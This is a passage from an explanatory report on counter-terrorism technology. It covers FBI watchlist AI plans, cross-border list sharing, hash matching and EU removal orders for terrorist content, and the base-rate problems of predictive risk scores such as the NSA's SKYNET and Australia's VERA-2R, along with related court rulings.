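- automatic reports built around an identifier
- questions in ordinary language
- charts and maps

The sixth is predictive modelling. The FBI used the notice to gather information and indicative prices at this stage, not to offer a contract.

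Reason, a libertarian magazine, obtained the procurement documents and published an article about them in July 2026. It concluded that the Screening Center hopes to use AI to predict who could be a terrorist. The FBI declined to comment. The passage that the magazine quotes is less clear. It requires the system to compare new data with existing records, looking for similarity and shared patterns, to "predict where additional relevant information may be derived across federated systems". Read literally, this means the software would predict where to find more data, not who will commit an attack.

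On this literal reading, the system might detect that Petrov's entry has no phone number and suggest a visa file that probably contains one. The same comparison could also turn up a stranger who lives in Petrov's building and sends money to the same town. An analyst might then look into the stranger and perhaps nominate him. Software built to complete existing entries could, with little change, be used to find new people to nominate, and the quoted passage does not rule this out. Reason's interpretation is therefore a plausible description of what the tool could do, although the document does not establish that the FBI intends this use.

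The FBI also asked for "traceable lineage", so that users can see which source each piece of data came from. Someone later reviewing a nomination could then confirm, for example, that the stranger's address came from a tax record and that the record was genuine. Tracing the source would not show whether living in Petrov's building is evidence of a link to terrorism.

Reason's headline called the project a "political watch list", partly because the document mentions National Security Presidential Memorandum 7. Both a 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism, which lists suspect beliefs, and a 2017 directive on sharing information about watchlisted people have that name. Reason itself thinks the document probably refers to the 2017 directive, so the mention is poor evidence that the FBI wants to use AI to find dissidents.

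Journalists have separately reported that the Screening Center has turned towards domestic politics. The administration renamed it from the Terrorist to the Threat Screening Center, which Reason interprets as a move towards a broader mission. The journalist Klippenstein's *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7* reported that the center was carrying out the 2025 memorandum. Within a week of the memorandum's signing, Klippenstein's *Trump’s NSPM-7 Alarms Law Firms While Congress Is Silent* cited unnamed sources who expected the FBI's domestic terrorism watchlist, then about 5,000 citizens, to double within months. Readers cannot assess these sources, and the government does not publish the figures that would show whether their forecast came true.

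In September 2026 the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, described AI as a tool for identifying threats and acting on them faster, according to CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*. Faster identification would send more names to the Screening Center's reviewers, who would have less time for each nomination unless the FBI also hired more reviewers.

### How lists travel between states

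Foreign governments that receive part of the American list can act on an entry without seeing the evidence behind it. They can also send entries to the United States, and many states are building systems that would make such exchanges routine. The UN's Countering Terrorist Travel Programme, one of the main sources of help, supplies the goTravel software. Such systems use passport identity details and booking records that airlines send to governments. The booking records can include a passenger's route and contact details. A national office compares the data with its watchlists and can alert border police to a passenger of interest.

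Azerbaijan shows what this help can mean in a repressive country. Just Security recounts that the UN programme gave the government legal advice and help with legislation, and inaugurated a new Passenger Information Centre in 2022. A 2023 evaluation listed Azerbaijan among the few countries with a pre-production version of goTravel, which was in place but not yet in live use. A year after that deployment, Amnesty International reported that the government had imprisoned 300 political activists, including at least 25 journalists. The authorities also arrested political refugees on their return after Germany deported them, and stopped a Nobel Prize nominee from leaving for a literary festival in Italy.

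The goTravel software was still not live in Azerbaijan when the article appeared in 2026, and the article says that the software did not directly facilitate the imprisonments. Its authors work for Privacy International and Statewatch, two groups that campaign against surveillance, and their criticism concerns everything else the UN provided. Statewatch argues that the UN helped to build the travel surveillance infrastructure behind the repression, and the article adds that the partnership may have made that infrastructure look legitimate.

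The point about legitimacy is the more convincing of the two. A government can keep a well-known writer in the country without a passenger database, by giving the writer's name to passport officers. The infrastructure would matter more for lesser-known people. With live passenger data, officials could learn that an obscure activist had booked a flight, and who else was on the booking, before any of them reached the airport.

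Sharing lists could also spread one government's definition of terrorism to countries that would not have adopted it themselves. Suppose a government lists a newspaper editor as a terrorist for publishing interviews with an exiled opposition party. If it asks Interpol to circulate the editor's name, an independent commission can examine whether the request is political. If it wants the editor on the Security Council's al-Qaeda sanctions list, an independent ombudsperson advises the committee that decides on listings and removals. But if it sends its watchlist directly to a neighbouring state, neither body has a role. The neighbour's border officer sees a correct match with a terrorist entry and detains the editor, who may have been travelling there to ask for asylum.

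A receiving state could protect itself by refusing to act on a foreign entry until the other government explained the grounds for it. That would slow the exchange, and some governments would refuse to give their reasons, to protect their informants. The receiving state would also reject some accurate warnings about dangerous people, which may be why states are tempted to accept each other's lists as they stand.

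## Removing terrorist content: matching, classifiers and government orders

Online platforms also share a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of terrorist pictures and videos. A company that receives a hash cannot see the file behind it until one of its users uploads a copy. Suppose Rana, a Syrian living in Lyon, obtains a video that an armed group filmed of itself shooting prisoners. She posts it with a caption that names the commander and asks relatives to help identify the dead. The group had already posted the same video as propaganda. Hash matching, a classifier, a government order or an informal police request could each lead to the removal of Rana's post, and her chances of getting it restored depend largely on which one did.

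### Matching known files

Hash matching would start when a moderator on another platform finds the armed group's upload and judges it to be terrorist content. Software converts the file into a hash, from which nobody can reconstruct the video, and the company adds the hash to the shared database with a label. When Rana uploads her copy to a second platform, that platform computes its hash and finds the match. In the process that GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes, the platform then sends the video to a human reviewer, who applies that company's own rules. Adding a hash to the database does not automatically remove anything from another member's site. GIFCT lets each company decide how to use the database, so the amount of human review can vary.

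Companies use perceptual hashes to catch altered copies. PDQ, an open-source method that Facebook released in 2019, reduces a picture to its coarse pattern of light and dark and records the pattern as 256 ones and zeros. Its designers suggest treating two pictures as the same if about 30 or fewer of those digits differ. A company that allows more differences will catch more cropped or blurred copies, but it will also flag more pictures that merely look alike.

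At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for some 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images and 79,000 videos). The label for the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, covers more than 90,000 hashes, and the label for the filmed killing of a man in Udaipur, India, covers nearly 120,000. These counts are probably so high because people keep uploading edited copies.

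A match is good evidence that two files are the same, but poor evidence of what the second person meant by posting the file. About three quarters of the database's behavioural labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, and only 2% are for imminent, credible threats. Rana's video has the same hash as the armed group's, so only a reviewer who reads her caption will notice that her post condemns the shooting the group's post glorified.

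Companies rarely check each other's entries. By the end of 2025, about 2% of the hashes had feedback from another member, most of it agreeing with the label. This is weak evidence of the accuracy of the other 98%, because companies chose which entries to comment on. Checking also gets harder over time, because a company may delete the original file when its retention period ends. Members may then withdraw the hash, but GIFCT does not say that they must. A working group has reviewed the database, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* reports that START, an American research consortium on terrorism, drew up recommendations on transparency and accuracy that GIFCT would carry out during 2025.

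### Judging new posts

Matching cannot find a video that nobody has yet added to the database, so platforms also use classifiers. A classifier learns from posts that people have labelled which words, images and sounds tend to go with terrorist material, and it gives every new post a score. The company might set thresholds so that any post scoring above 0.95 is deleted, those between 0.6 and 0.95 go to a moderator and the rest are left alone. Rana's video contains guns, bodies and the group's flag, and might score 0.97. Her caption would lower the score only if the classifier processed captions and had been trained on enough posts that used such footage to accuse someone.

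A company can lower the deletion threshold to catch more propaganda, but this also deletes more posts like Rana's. It can also hire more moderators, but FRA found that reviewers often lack the time, language skills or working conditions to correct the software's mistakes. Arabic is particularly difficult because a word can have different meanings in different dialects. Most of the officials FRA interviewed said automated tools could not replace experienced human judgement in their own work.

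### Orders and referrals

EU removal orders rest on Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since mid-2022 and covers any platform that serves the EU public. The orders usually come from a police force, an intelligence agency or a media regulator, and seldom from a court. They can target instructions for making weapons and posts that solicit, threaten or incite terrorist offences, including by glorifying them. The regulation exempts private messages and material shared for journalism, research, art or education. Rana's post should therefore be safe if the official who sees it understands its purpose.

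If the official misunderstands and issues an order, the platform has one hour to comply. A platform must be told about the procedure at least 12 hours before its first order. It can delay if the order contains an obvious error or if a technical problem prevents removal, but not because it thinks the post is lawful. It may leave the post visible outside the EU. The platform must comply before it can go to court or, if the order came from another member state, ask the authority in its own country to examine it. A platform that receives two orders within 12 months may also be formally designated as "exposed" to terrorist content. If designated, it must take further measures, which can include more use of classifiers on everyone's posts.

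A referral is a message telling a platform that a post may break the platform's own terms. It comes from the police or from a unit that Europol, the EU's police agency, set up in 2015, and the platform decides what to do. Authorities told FRA that referrals are more practical and flexible than orders, and they use them far more. According to the European Commission's latest evaluation of the regulation, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), member states issued more than 3,400 orders and almost 190,000 referrals between July 2023 and October 2026, or about 55 referrals for every order.

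The difference matters most to someone who later wants to know whether the state was right.

| | Removal order | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the post must go | A public authority | The platform, after a tip from an authority |
| Rule that the decision applies | The legal definition of terrorist content | The platform's terms |
| Public count under the regulation | Yes, every year | None |
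| Copy of the removed post | The platform must keep one for a time | The regulation does not require one |
| What Rana can ask a court to annul | The order | Nothing comparable, because the authority issued no order |

If Rana complains about a referral, the police can say they only made a suggestion and the platform can say it applied its own terms, and both replies could be true. Referrals are gentler than orders in that a platform may refuse them. But some of FRA's interviewees thought that certain companies remove referred posts without properly assessing them because an order might follow. FRA recommends that authorities report on referrals too, which should be feasible because Europol's request-handling platform already produces the totals. The European Commission said in February 2026 that it would consider revising the regulation after the evaluation.

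Orders leave more to review, but FRA reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet challenged one in court. A post about this week's news may be worthless by the time a judge rules on it. Rana might also have to sue in Germany over an order from the German police. She might not even know about the order, because an authority can, on public-security grounds, temporarily forbid the platform to tell her.

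The evaluation also found, using data up to April 2025, that platforms removed the content after 92% of orders. According to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026), the Commission concluded that the rules had been effective in curbing terrorism and extremism online. The 92% figure measures how often platforms complied and doesn't show how many orders were mistaken. Countries also use the power very unevenly. The Irish police issued one order in 2025, as the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* reports, far fewer than the German police.

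### Whether removal has to take an hour

The Christchurch attack is the best argument for removing terrorist content quickly and automatically. The gunman killed 51 people and broadcast the shooting live on Facebook. The company said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. Human moderators could not have watched that many copies. The footage has since inspired other attackers, so each hour it stayed online may have done harm that removing it later could not undo. The officials, company staff and outside experts FRA interviewed all accepted that such material needs to come down quickly.

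Some doubted that all the content the regulation covers is equally urgent, and authorities do not always treat it as urgent. Some accept removal within 24 hours, and experts outside government described officials who collect several posts before sending the orders together, leaving the platform one hour to deal with all of them. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar one-hour rule in 2020. Small companies are especially likely to delete content before checking the order, because they fear a fine and have no lawyer to tell them if the order is wrong.

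FRA suggests letting a platform with a well-founded doubt challenge an order before it removes the post. Another option is to keep the one-hour limit for footage of a recent attack and allow a day for other material. Under either rule, some propaganda would stay up longer. That seems acceptable for a year-old speech that an official thinks glorifies violence, but not for the live broadcast of a massacre.

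### Evidence of wrongful removal

The largest counts of lost material come from people who document wars. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the roughly 5,400 social media posts it had cited as evidence in its publications since 2007 and found that about 11% were gone. The Syrian Archive, a project that preserves footage of the Syrian war, found that about a fifth of the 1.75 million YouTube videos it had catalogued by June 2020 were no longer available.

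Neither figure measures the rate of wrongful removal, because some people delete their own videos or close their accounts, and platforms may remove posts for reasons unrelated to terrorism. The Human Rights Watch sample is smaller but more informative, because researchers had already judged each item worth citing as evidence of abuse. Both counts also omit whatever disappeared before anyone catalogued it, which could be a lot in a war, where the earliest footage often comes from people with no connection to an archive.

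Losing removed posts can affect prosecutions. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, that relied partly on execution videos from social media. The EU regulation's duty to preserve removed posts helps only a little, because it initially lasts six months and a war-crimes inquiry may begin years later. The duty also exists for complaints, court review and terrorism investigations, not war-crimes inquiries.

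The most useful study of differences between languages is one that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), published in 2022. BSR used Meta's internal data and interviews with people affected to examine how Facebook and Instagram had handled posts during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and that its systems proactively flagged Arabic posts at a much higher rate. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR found no intention to discriminate, and linked some of the excess removals of Arabic content to Meta's rules on terrorist groups, which draw on American legal lists. Because BSR had access to internal data, its findings are stronger evidence than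 users' complaints alone. But the public report did not give the underlying error rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many posts Meta wrongly removed.

The European evidence is more mixed. FRA interviewed 62 practitioners and experts and found plausible ways lawful posts could be removed, but it did not measure how often this happens, and several important platforms refused to take part. According to figures FRA obtained, about 84% of orders up to March 2025 concerned jihadist content and 13% concerned right-wing content. Jihadists carried out 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, including the deadliest, which explains some of the imbalance. The imbalance does not show that any particular order was wrong, but it does mean that Muslims will bear more of the mistakes if officials err equally often on both kinds of content.

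In the Netherlands, WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), carried out by the consultancy Ecorys, found no evidence of excessive removal of lawful content, but found the law's wider effect hard to measure. This is somewhat reassuring about the Dutch authorities, although an evaluator can usually recognise a wrongful removal only if somebody kept the post or complained.

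### India's Sahyog portal

In India, the legal status of government takedown requests is disputed. The Sahyog portal automates official notices telling platforms to remove unlawful content, including terrorist material. The portal relies on Section 79 of the Information Technology Act rather than the formal blocking procedure in Section 69A. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what users post, but a platform that ignores an official notice loses that protection. A notice is therefore less formal than a blocking order but much harder to refuse than a European referral.

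X, formerly Twitter, asked the Karnataka High Court to rule that officials could demand removals only under Section 69A. The government described its Sahyog portal as a tool for cooperation, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*. On 24 September 2025 a single judge rejected X's petition and called the portal "an instrument of public good", according to The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*. The judge also held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens.

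JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls this reasoning weak, noting that the constitution's guarantee of equality applies to foreign companies and that another Indian high court has let them bring such cases. The ruling leaves the free-speech argument to Indian users, who may not know that their posts were removed because of an official notice.

X appealed on 14 November 2025, as Plumber (2025) reported in *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*. It told the court that it had received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, to show that it did not intend to defy Indian law. LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* puts the compliance rate at 91.49%, almost the same as the EU figure for removal orders. The total does not show how many requests concerned terrorism,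 but it suggests that even a company willing to sue the government refuses fairly few of its requests. In March 2026 the court asked the government to respond to the appeal, according to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition* (2026).

### Proving who approved a secret list

Companies have good reason to keep lists of hashes secret, since a propagandist with the list could edit a video until it no longer matched. But secrecy would also let a government add the hash of a protest poster unnoticed. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes a partial solution. It was designed for images of child sexual abuse on services with end-to-end encryption, where the company cannot read users' messages and can only compare them with a list through special cryptography.

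Their main proof concerns who approved the list:

1. Several outside groups, such as child-protection organisations, examine the list and approve it with digital signatures.
2. The service publishes a scrambled version, which its software uses for matching and which does not reveal the hashes.
3. The service also publishes a mathematical proof that the scrambled list is the one those groups approved.
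4. Anyone can check the proof, which will fail if somebody has added an unapproved hash.

Two further protocols would strengthen these checks. One would let the service prove that a particular lawful file is not on the list, and the other would ensure that users eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their files. Strike organisers, for example, could ask for proof that their poster is not on the list, without being shown what is on it. But they would have to think to ask, and proof about the poster would not cover photographs of their march.

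None of this mathematics can establish what the files on the list contain. An approving group that receives only hashes cannot judge the files. It would need to see each one, compute the hash itself and decide whether the content belongs on the list, and the public would have to trust that it did so carefully. This is harder for terrorist content than for the child abuse images that Scheffler and colleagues addressed. An image of child abuse is illegal almost regardless of who shares it or why, while the lawfulness of an execution video often depends on the caption. Even if an honest group approved the hash of the armed group's video and every proof succeeded, the system would still flag Rana's post.

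The proposal would be more useful against secret additions. To add the strike poster to the list, a government would have to persuade or coerce the groups that approve additions. This would be difficult if the groups worked in several countries and had different funders, but easy if that government had chosen them.

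## Predictive risk scores and the arithmetic of rare events

Watchlists and hash matching start with a person or a file that somebody has already judged to be terrorist. Governments use risk scores to find people whom nobody has judged yet, or to estimate what a known extremist will do next. Terrorists are so rare among travellers and phone users that even a very accurate score will mostly flag innocent people.

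### Three kinds of score

Border agencies run rules or models on travel data. Suppose Nadia, a nurse in Brussels, learns that her father has died in Istanbul. She goes to a small travel agency, pays cash for a flight leaving in two days and packs a large suitcase for a short stay. Her airline sends the booking to a national office called a passenger information unit, which compares it with a set of criteria. Nadia could meet all four of the criteria that a European Commission review (2020) gives as examples: cash payments, last-minute bookings, luggage that does not suit the length of the trip, and travel agencies that traffickers are known to use.

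Intelligence services run models on communications data, such as which phones contact each other, where those phones go and which web pages people open. These models also cover whole populations, but their data describe people's daily lives rather than a single journey.

Professionals also fill in questionnaires about people who have already come to official attention, most of them convicted offenders. Australia uses VERA-2R, in which an assessor rates factors such as the person's beliefs and past behaviour, then makes an overall judgement. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use ERG22+, and German police use RADAR-iTE. None of these tools needs AI. The people they cover are far more likely to be dangerous than a random airline passenger, so at the same accuracy, a much smaller share of those flagged would be false alarms.

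### Why most flags are wrong

Three numbers determine how many flags are right. The base rate, p, is the share of the population who are terrorists. The detection rate, s, is the share of terrorists whom the system flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else whom it flags. If the system screens N people:

1. There are Np terrorists, and the system flags sNp of them.
2. There are N(1 − p) other people, and the system flags fN(1 − p) of them.
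3. The share of flags that are right is the first group of flags divided by all the flags. N cancels, which leaves:

**sp / (sp + f(1 − p))**

Suppose a system screens 100 million travellers, of whom 100, or one in a million, are terrorists. It catches 99% of the terrorists and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 99 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so about one flag in a thousand is correct.

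People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. If software with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags Nadia, she is still 99.9% likely to be innocent. A border officer who saw the supplier truthfully advertise that rate might instead conclude that she is 99.9% likely to be a terrorist. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because software that flagged nobody would be right about 99.9999% of travellers.

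The flag still raises the chance that Nadia is a terrorist from one in a million to about one in a thousand. An agency that can examine only some passengers would do much better to start with the flagged ones than to choose at random.

### Ranking people for closer review

Defenders of risk scores reply that a score only ranks people for a human to examine. Whether this works depends on the number of flags and the number of reviewers. The table uses the same 100 terrorists and 99% detection rate, and assumes that each reviewer checks about 2,000 flags a year, spending a little under an hour on each.

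| False-positive rate | False flags a year | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | About 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | About 1 in 11 | 1, part-time |

A large state can afford 50 reviewers, so the reply has some force. If the agency has only 20, they can spend about 20 minutes on each flag or examine only the 40,000 highest scores. The second option works if the terrorists tend to score higher than the flagged innocent people. If they don't, the reviewers will see only about 40 of the 99. The lower rows of the table are also optimistic, because an agency usually reduces false positives by raising the score needed for a flag, which also makes it miss more terrorists.

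Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 90% of the flagged terrorists and clear 99% of the innocent people. They will pass on 89 terrorists and about 1,000 others, a list that investigators can manage and on which roughly one person in 12 is a terrorist. But if they trust the software and clear only half of the innocent people, they will pass on 50,000 of them. Reviewers also need information that the software did not use, because someone who sees only Nadia's cash payment, travel agency and suitcase can do little more than apply the same rule again.

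The harm to the people flagged depends on what the review involves. An official might check Nadia's name against a few databases without her noticing, or might question her for three hours while she misses the funeral. Running database checks on 100,000 innocent people a year is much easier to defend than questioning them all for hours. The prospect of flagging so many innocent people restrains only a government that minds troubling them, so it did not stop China from using its scoring platform in Xinjiang.

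### Whether reviewers correct the machine

In 2019, according to the European Commission, automated processing flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected, and the units passed on 0.11% after human review. For every million passengers, that is 5,900 flagged and 1,100 passed on. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%. In its 2022 ruling on the system, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) concluded that at least five in six of the people flagged in those two years were incorrect matches. The Commission's rounded percentages imply a slightly lower share for 2019.

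These figures do not measure how well the criteria find terrorists. They also count matches against police databases, where a common name can cause a false match, and they cover other serious crimes such as drug trafficking. A confirmed match means a reviewer thought the passenger deserved a closer look, and many of those passengers may have been innocent too.

The Commission supports the system mainly with examples. In one, the criteria flagged a passenger as possibly travelling to a terrorist training camp. Officials found that the passenger had made the trip many times while trying to hide the destination, and later confirmed that the passenger belonged to a violent extremist organisation. In another, criteria that officials had written after arresting other smugglers led them to a previously unknown passenger carrying four kilograms of heroin. National authorities chose these cases, so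 the examples show that the method can work but not how often it does.

The rejected flags are at least evidence that reviewers do not approve everything the software sends them. It is harder to know how much the software influenced them in the cases they confirmed. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion automation bias, and they have produced it in laboratory experiments. In flight simulators, for example, volunteers acted on a wrong prompt or overlooked a problem because no prompt appeared. The size of the effect could be quite different in a passenger unit, where an officer may have hours to decide rather than the seconds a volunteer has in a simulator.

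An agency could measure the effect on its own staff by mixing the records of randomly chosen passengers with the real flags, without telling reviewers which were which, and comparing how often they passed on each. If reviewers passed on the random passengers nearly as often as the real flags, either they were trusting the label or the criteria were worthless. The agency would have to remove the random passengers before the referrals reached a border officer, so that nobody was stopped because of the test.

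### SKYNET, an American experiment on phone data

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) made public slides from June 2012 in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, described the best-known model run on communications data. To find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders, the NSA started with seven known courier phones and searched about 55 million others seen in Pakistan for similar patterns of use and travel.

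The analysts trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, on six of the seven phones and 100,000 phones drawn at random, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. They then tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated the process with each of the seven left out in turn. When they set the model to miss half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the ordinary phones. After they added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", that rate fell to 0.008%.

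Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that the first rate would wrongly flag about 99,000 of 55 million phones. The second would wrongly flag about 4,400. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers, a number invented for illustration, the better model would find 50 of them, and about one in 90 flagged phones would belong to a courier.

The rates are also uncertain. With only seven known couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that a random forest is a good method, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate (*Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*).

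The NSA also tried the model as a ranking tool, with better results. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, when chance would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that their approach was promising. The result shows that the model could find the kind of phone the agency already considered suspicious, but not that the owners of those 21 phones were couriers. It is even weaker evidence about the owners of the other 479.

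One slide shows why resemblance is weak evidence. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, whom the slide lists as working for Al Jazeera. Reporting on armed groups can involve much the same travel as carrying messages for them. The slide also gives his number in the classified American database of terrorist identities, so an analyst who looked him up would have found an entry that seemed to confirm the score. If officials had created that entry because of his contacts as a journalist, the score and the entry would have rested on largely the same evidence.

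The slides do not support 2016 press reports suggesting that the model might be killing thousands of innocent people through drone strikes. Jim Treinen, a security researcher quoted by SC Magazine, thought the algorithm more likely advised human analysts, "or at least I would hope so". Popular Science pointed out that the NSA could have refined or discarded the model since the slides were made. The slides are useful as a rare record of how an agency tested such a score, but poor evidence of what intelligence services can do in 2026.

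More powerful models would reduce the false-positive rate but would still be limited by the shortage of past cases that McCallum described. The same would be true of any model that the FBI's Threat Screening Center might use to suggest new names for the watchlist.

### Testing the questionnaires

Rarity is less of a problem when assessing convicted terrorists. Suppose 200 of them are due for release and ten would commit another terrorist offence. A questionnaire that identifies eight of the ten, and wrongly rates 20% of the others as high risk, will flag 46 people, about one in six of whom would reoffend. That is far better than one in a thousand, but a mistake can do much more harm, because some countries use the result to decide whether to keep people in prison after they have served their full sentences.

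Researchers mainly test how well the ratings from such tools distinguish people who go on to offend from people who don't (predictive validity) and how consistently different assessors rate the same person (inter-rater reliability).

The Australian government commissioned Corner and Taylor, two academics at the Australian National University, to study VERA-2R and a second Australian tool, Radar, which is unrelated to Germany's RADAR-iTE. For *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, they reviewed the research behind each tool and ran an experiment in which assessors rated written case histories. VERA-2R had poor predictive validity and Radar had good predictive validity, at least for the sample. Neither reached an acceptable standard of agreement between assessors, who also found the tools complex and tiring to use.

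Radar's better result may have little to do with the tool itself, because the assessors' comments suggested that they had relied on their own knowledge and experience instead. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it makes the score hard to interpret, since a court told that a validated tool rated a man as high risk may be hearing one assessor's opinion.

The tools also had weak foundations. Corner and Taylor found that the manuals relied mostly on theoretical claims, second-hand citations and media articles. They counted more than 1,500 variables that other studies had linked to radicalisation or violent extremism, of which VERA-2R covered 14.2% and Radar 5.9%. The low coverage matters less than these figures suggest, since a questionnaire with 1,500 questions would be useless. A more serious problem is that only three themes were consistent across the research: social networks, being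 male and being younger. Neither tool dealt directly with social networks, and the other two themes describe a large part of the population.

The New Daily (2023) reported that the study found the tools predicted no better than a coin flip. This fairly summarises the researchers' doubts about the evidence behind both tools, but omits Radar's good result in the experiment. The researchers warned that results in real assessments would probably differ, and said that a tool which predicts poorly may still help staff plan a person's supervision. Using VERA-2R to decide what counselling a prisoner needs is easier to justify than using it to keep him locked up.

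A later study had partly different results. *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment (2024)*, published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, applied VERA-2R to 50 extremist offenders and found good agreement between assessors. However, the two assessors were trained researchers who also wrote the study, and they probably understood the questions more similarly than two prison psychologists in different cities would. Like the earlier study, it found that VERA-2R had low predictive validity. Neither study's results can simply be applied to ERG22+ or RADAR-iTE, which use different questions to assess different people.

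### The study that defendants did not see

Corner and Taylor finished their report for Australia's Department of Home Affairs in May 2020, when Abdul Nacer Benbrika was nearing the end of a 15-year sentence for two terrorism offences. The government asked a court for a continuing detention order, which keeps a person in prison after the sentence ends because of the risk he poses. VERA-2R is one of the tools the government uses to support such requests. Benbrika's lawyers were not given the report, according to AAP's *Probe of Dutton overseeing terror case document failure*.

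The order took effect in November 2020. According to Shepparton News' *Secret report on terrorist assessment reveals problems*, a majority of Australia's High Court upheld such orders three months later, reasoning that their purpose was to protect the public, not to punish. When Benbrika's lawyers eventually learned of the study, they used it to start new proceedings.

A Guardian article reposted by the AI Incident Database reports that the federal government also kept the study from lawyers for other convicted offenders, from its own expert witnesses and from the state of New South Wales, which used VERA-2R to justify detention and other restrictions. An expert could therefore have testified honestly about a prisoner's score without knowing that the government held a study questioning the tool.

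The study might not have changed the outcome, since a judge might have ordered Benbrika's detention based on his record and other evidence. But his lawyers could have asked the government's expert why two assessors might rate the same man differently, and the judge could have decided how much weight to give the answer. A Victorian Supreme Court judge later called the failure to disclose expert reports "serious interference". The judge referred the matter to Australia's national-security law monitor, but the monitor's remit covered only legislation. The government then appointed a former Federal Court judge, Alan Robertson, to investigate. Home Affairs, meanwhile, defended its continued use of both tools in May 2023.

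### What European courts allow

European courts have accepted automated analysis in principle but restricted it in different ways. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the law behind the passenger-data system. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the EU directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

The directive requires units to use "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that it might be impossible to work out why such a program had flagged Nadia, which would leave the human reviewer with nothing to check. She would also struggle to challenge the result in court, particularly if she suspected discrimination.

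It is less clear whether a unit may train a model on past cases, freeze it and have an official approve it. Such a model does not change its own criteria, so the wording of the ban does not seem to cover it. But if the frozen model is too complicated to explain, the court's concerns about review and legal remedies apply just as strongly. A short list of rules that a model helped find and an official can read and defend would be much safer legally.

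The court also required the criteria to take account of facts that point towards innocence, which in Nadia's case might be a return ticket or years of visits to the same family. Officials may pass on a flagged passenger's case only if their review leaves reasonable suspicion, and no authority may make a decision that significantly harms her based on automated processing alone. Privacy International similarly argues that an AI assessment alone should not count as reasonable suspicion, because its predictions are probabilistic. The conclusion seems right for mass screening, but that argument would also rule out an informant's tip, which is only probably true. The better reason is that few of the flags are correct.

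These requirements depend on national authorities carrying them out. The European Commission found in 2020 that four member states had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria. Authorities also said that their systems blocked data on religion and ethnicity, and the Commission concluded that nobody could base criteria on them. But a rule about certain routes or travel agencies can single out much the same people as a rule about religion or ethnicity. The court held that the ban also covers this kind of indirect discrimination. The Commission is now evaluating the directive, according to its page *Passenger name record (PNR)*.

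Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, focused on when the police may run an analysis at all. Its *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) summarises the ruling on two state laws that let the police link their databases and search them for patterns. Police in Hesse did this thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used its power. The laws placed almost no limits on the data or the methods, so they would have allowed self-learning software and predictions of how dangerous a person was. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, even though the technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available.

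Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that data analysis this intrusive is allowed only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when there is an identifiable danger. A legislature can set a lower threshold if it strictly limits the data and methods. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own, under tighter conditions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

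Requiring an identifiable danger also raises the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the police have good evidence that one of 1,000 people connected to a group is planning an attack. If they run the same software, with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, they can expect about one true flag and one false one. About half of the flags would be correct, compared with one in a thousand at the airport. In practice the share would probably be lower, because innocent members of the group resemble the attacker more than ordinary travellers do.

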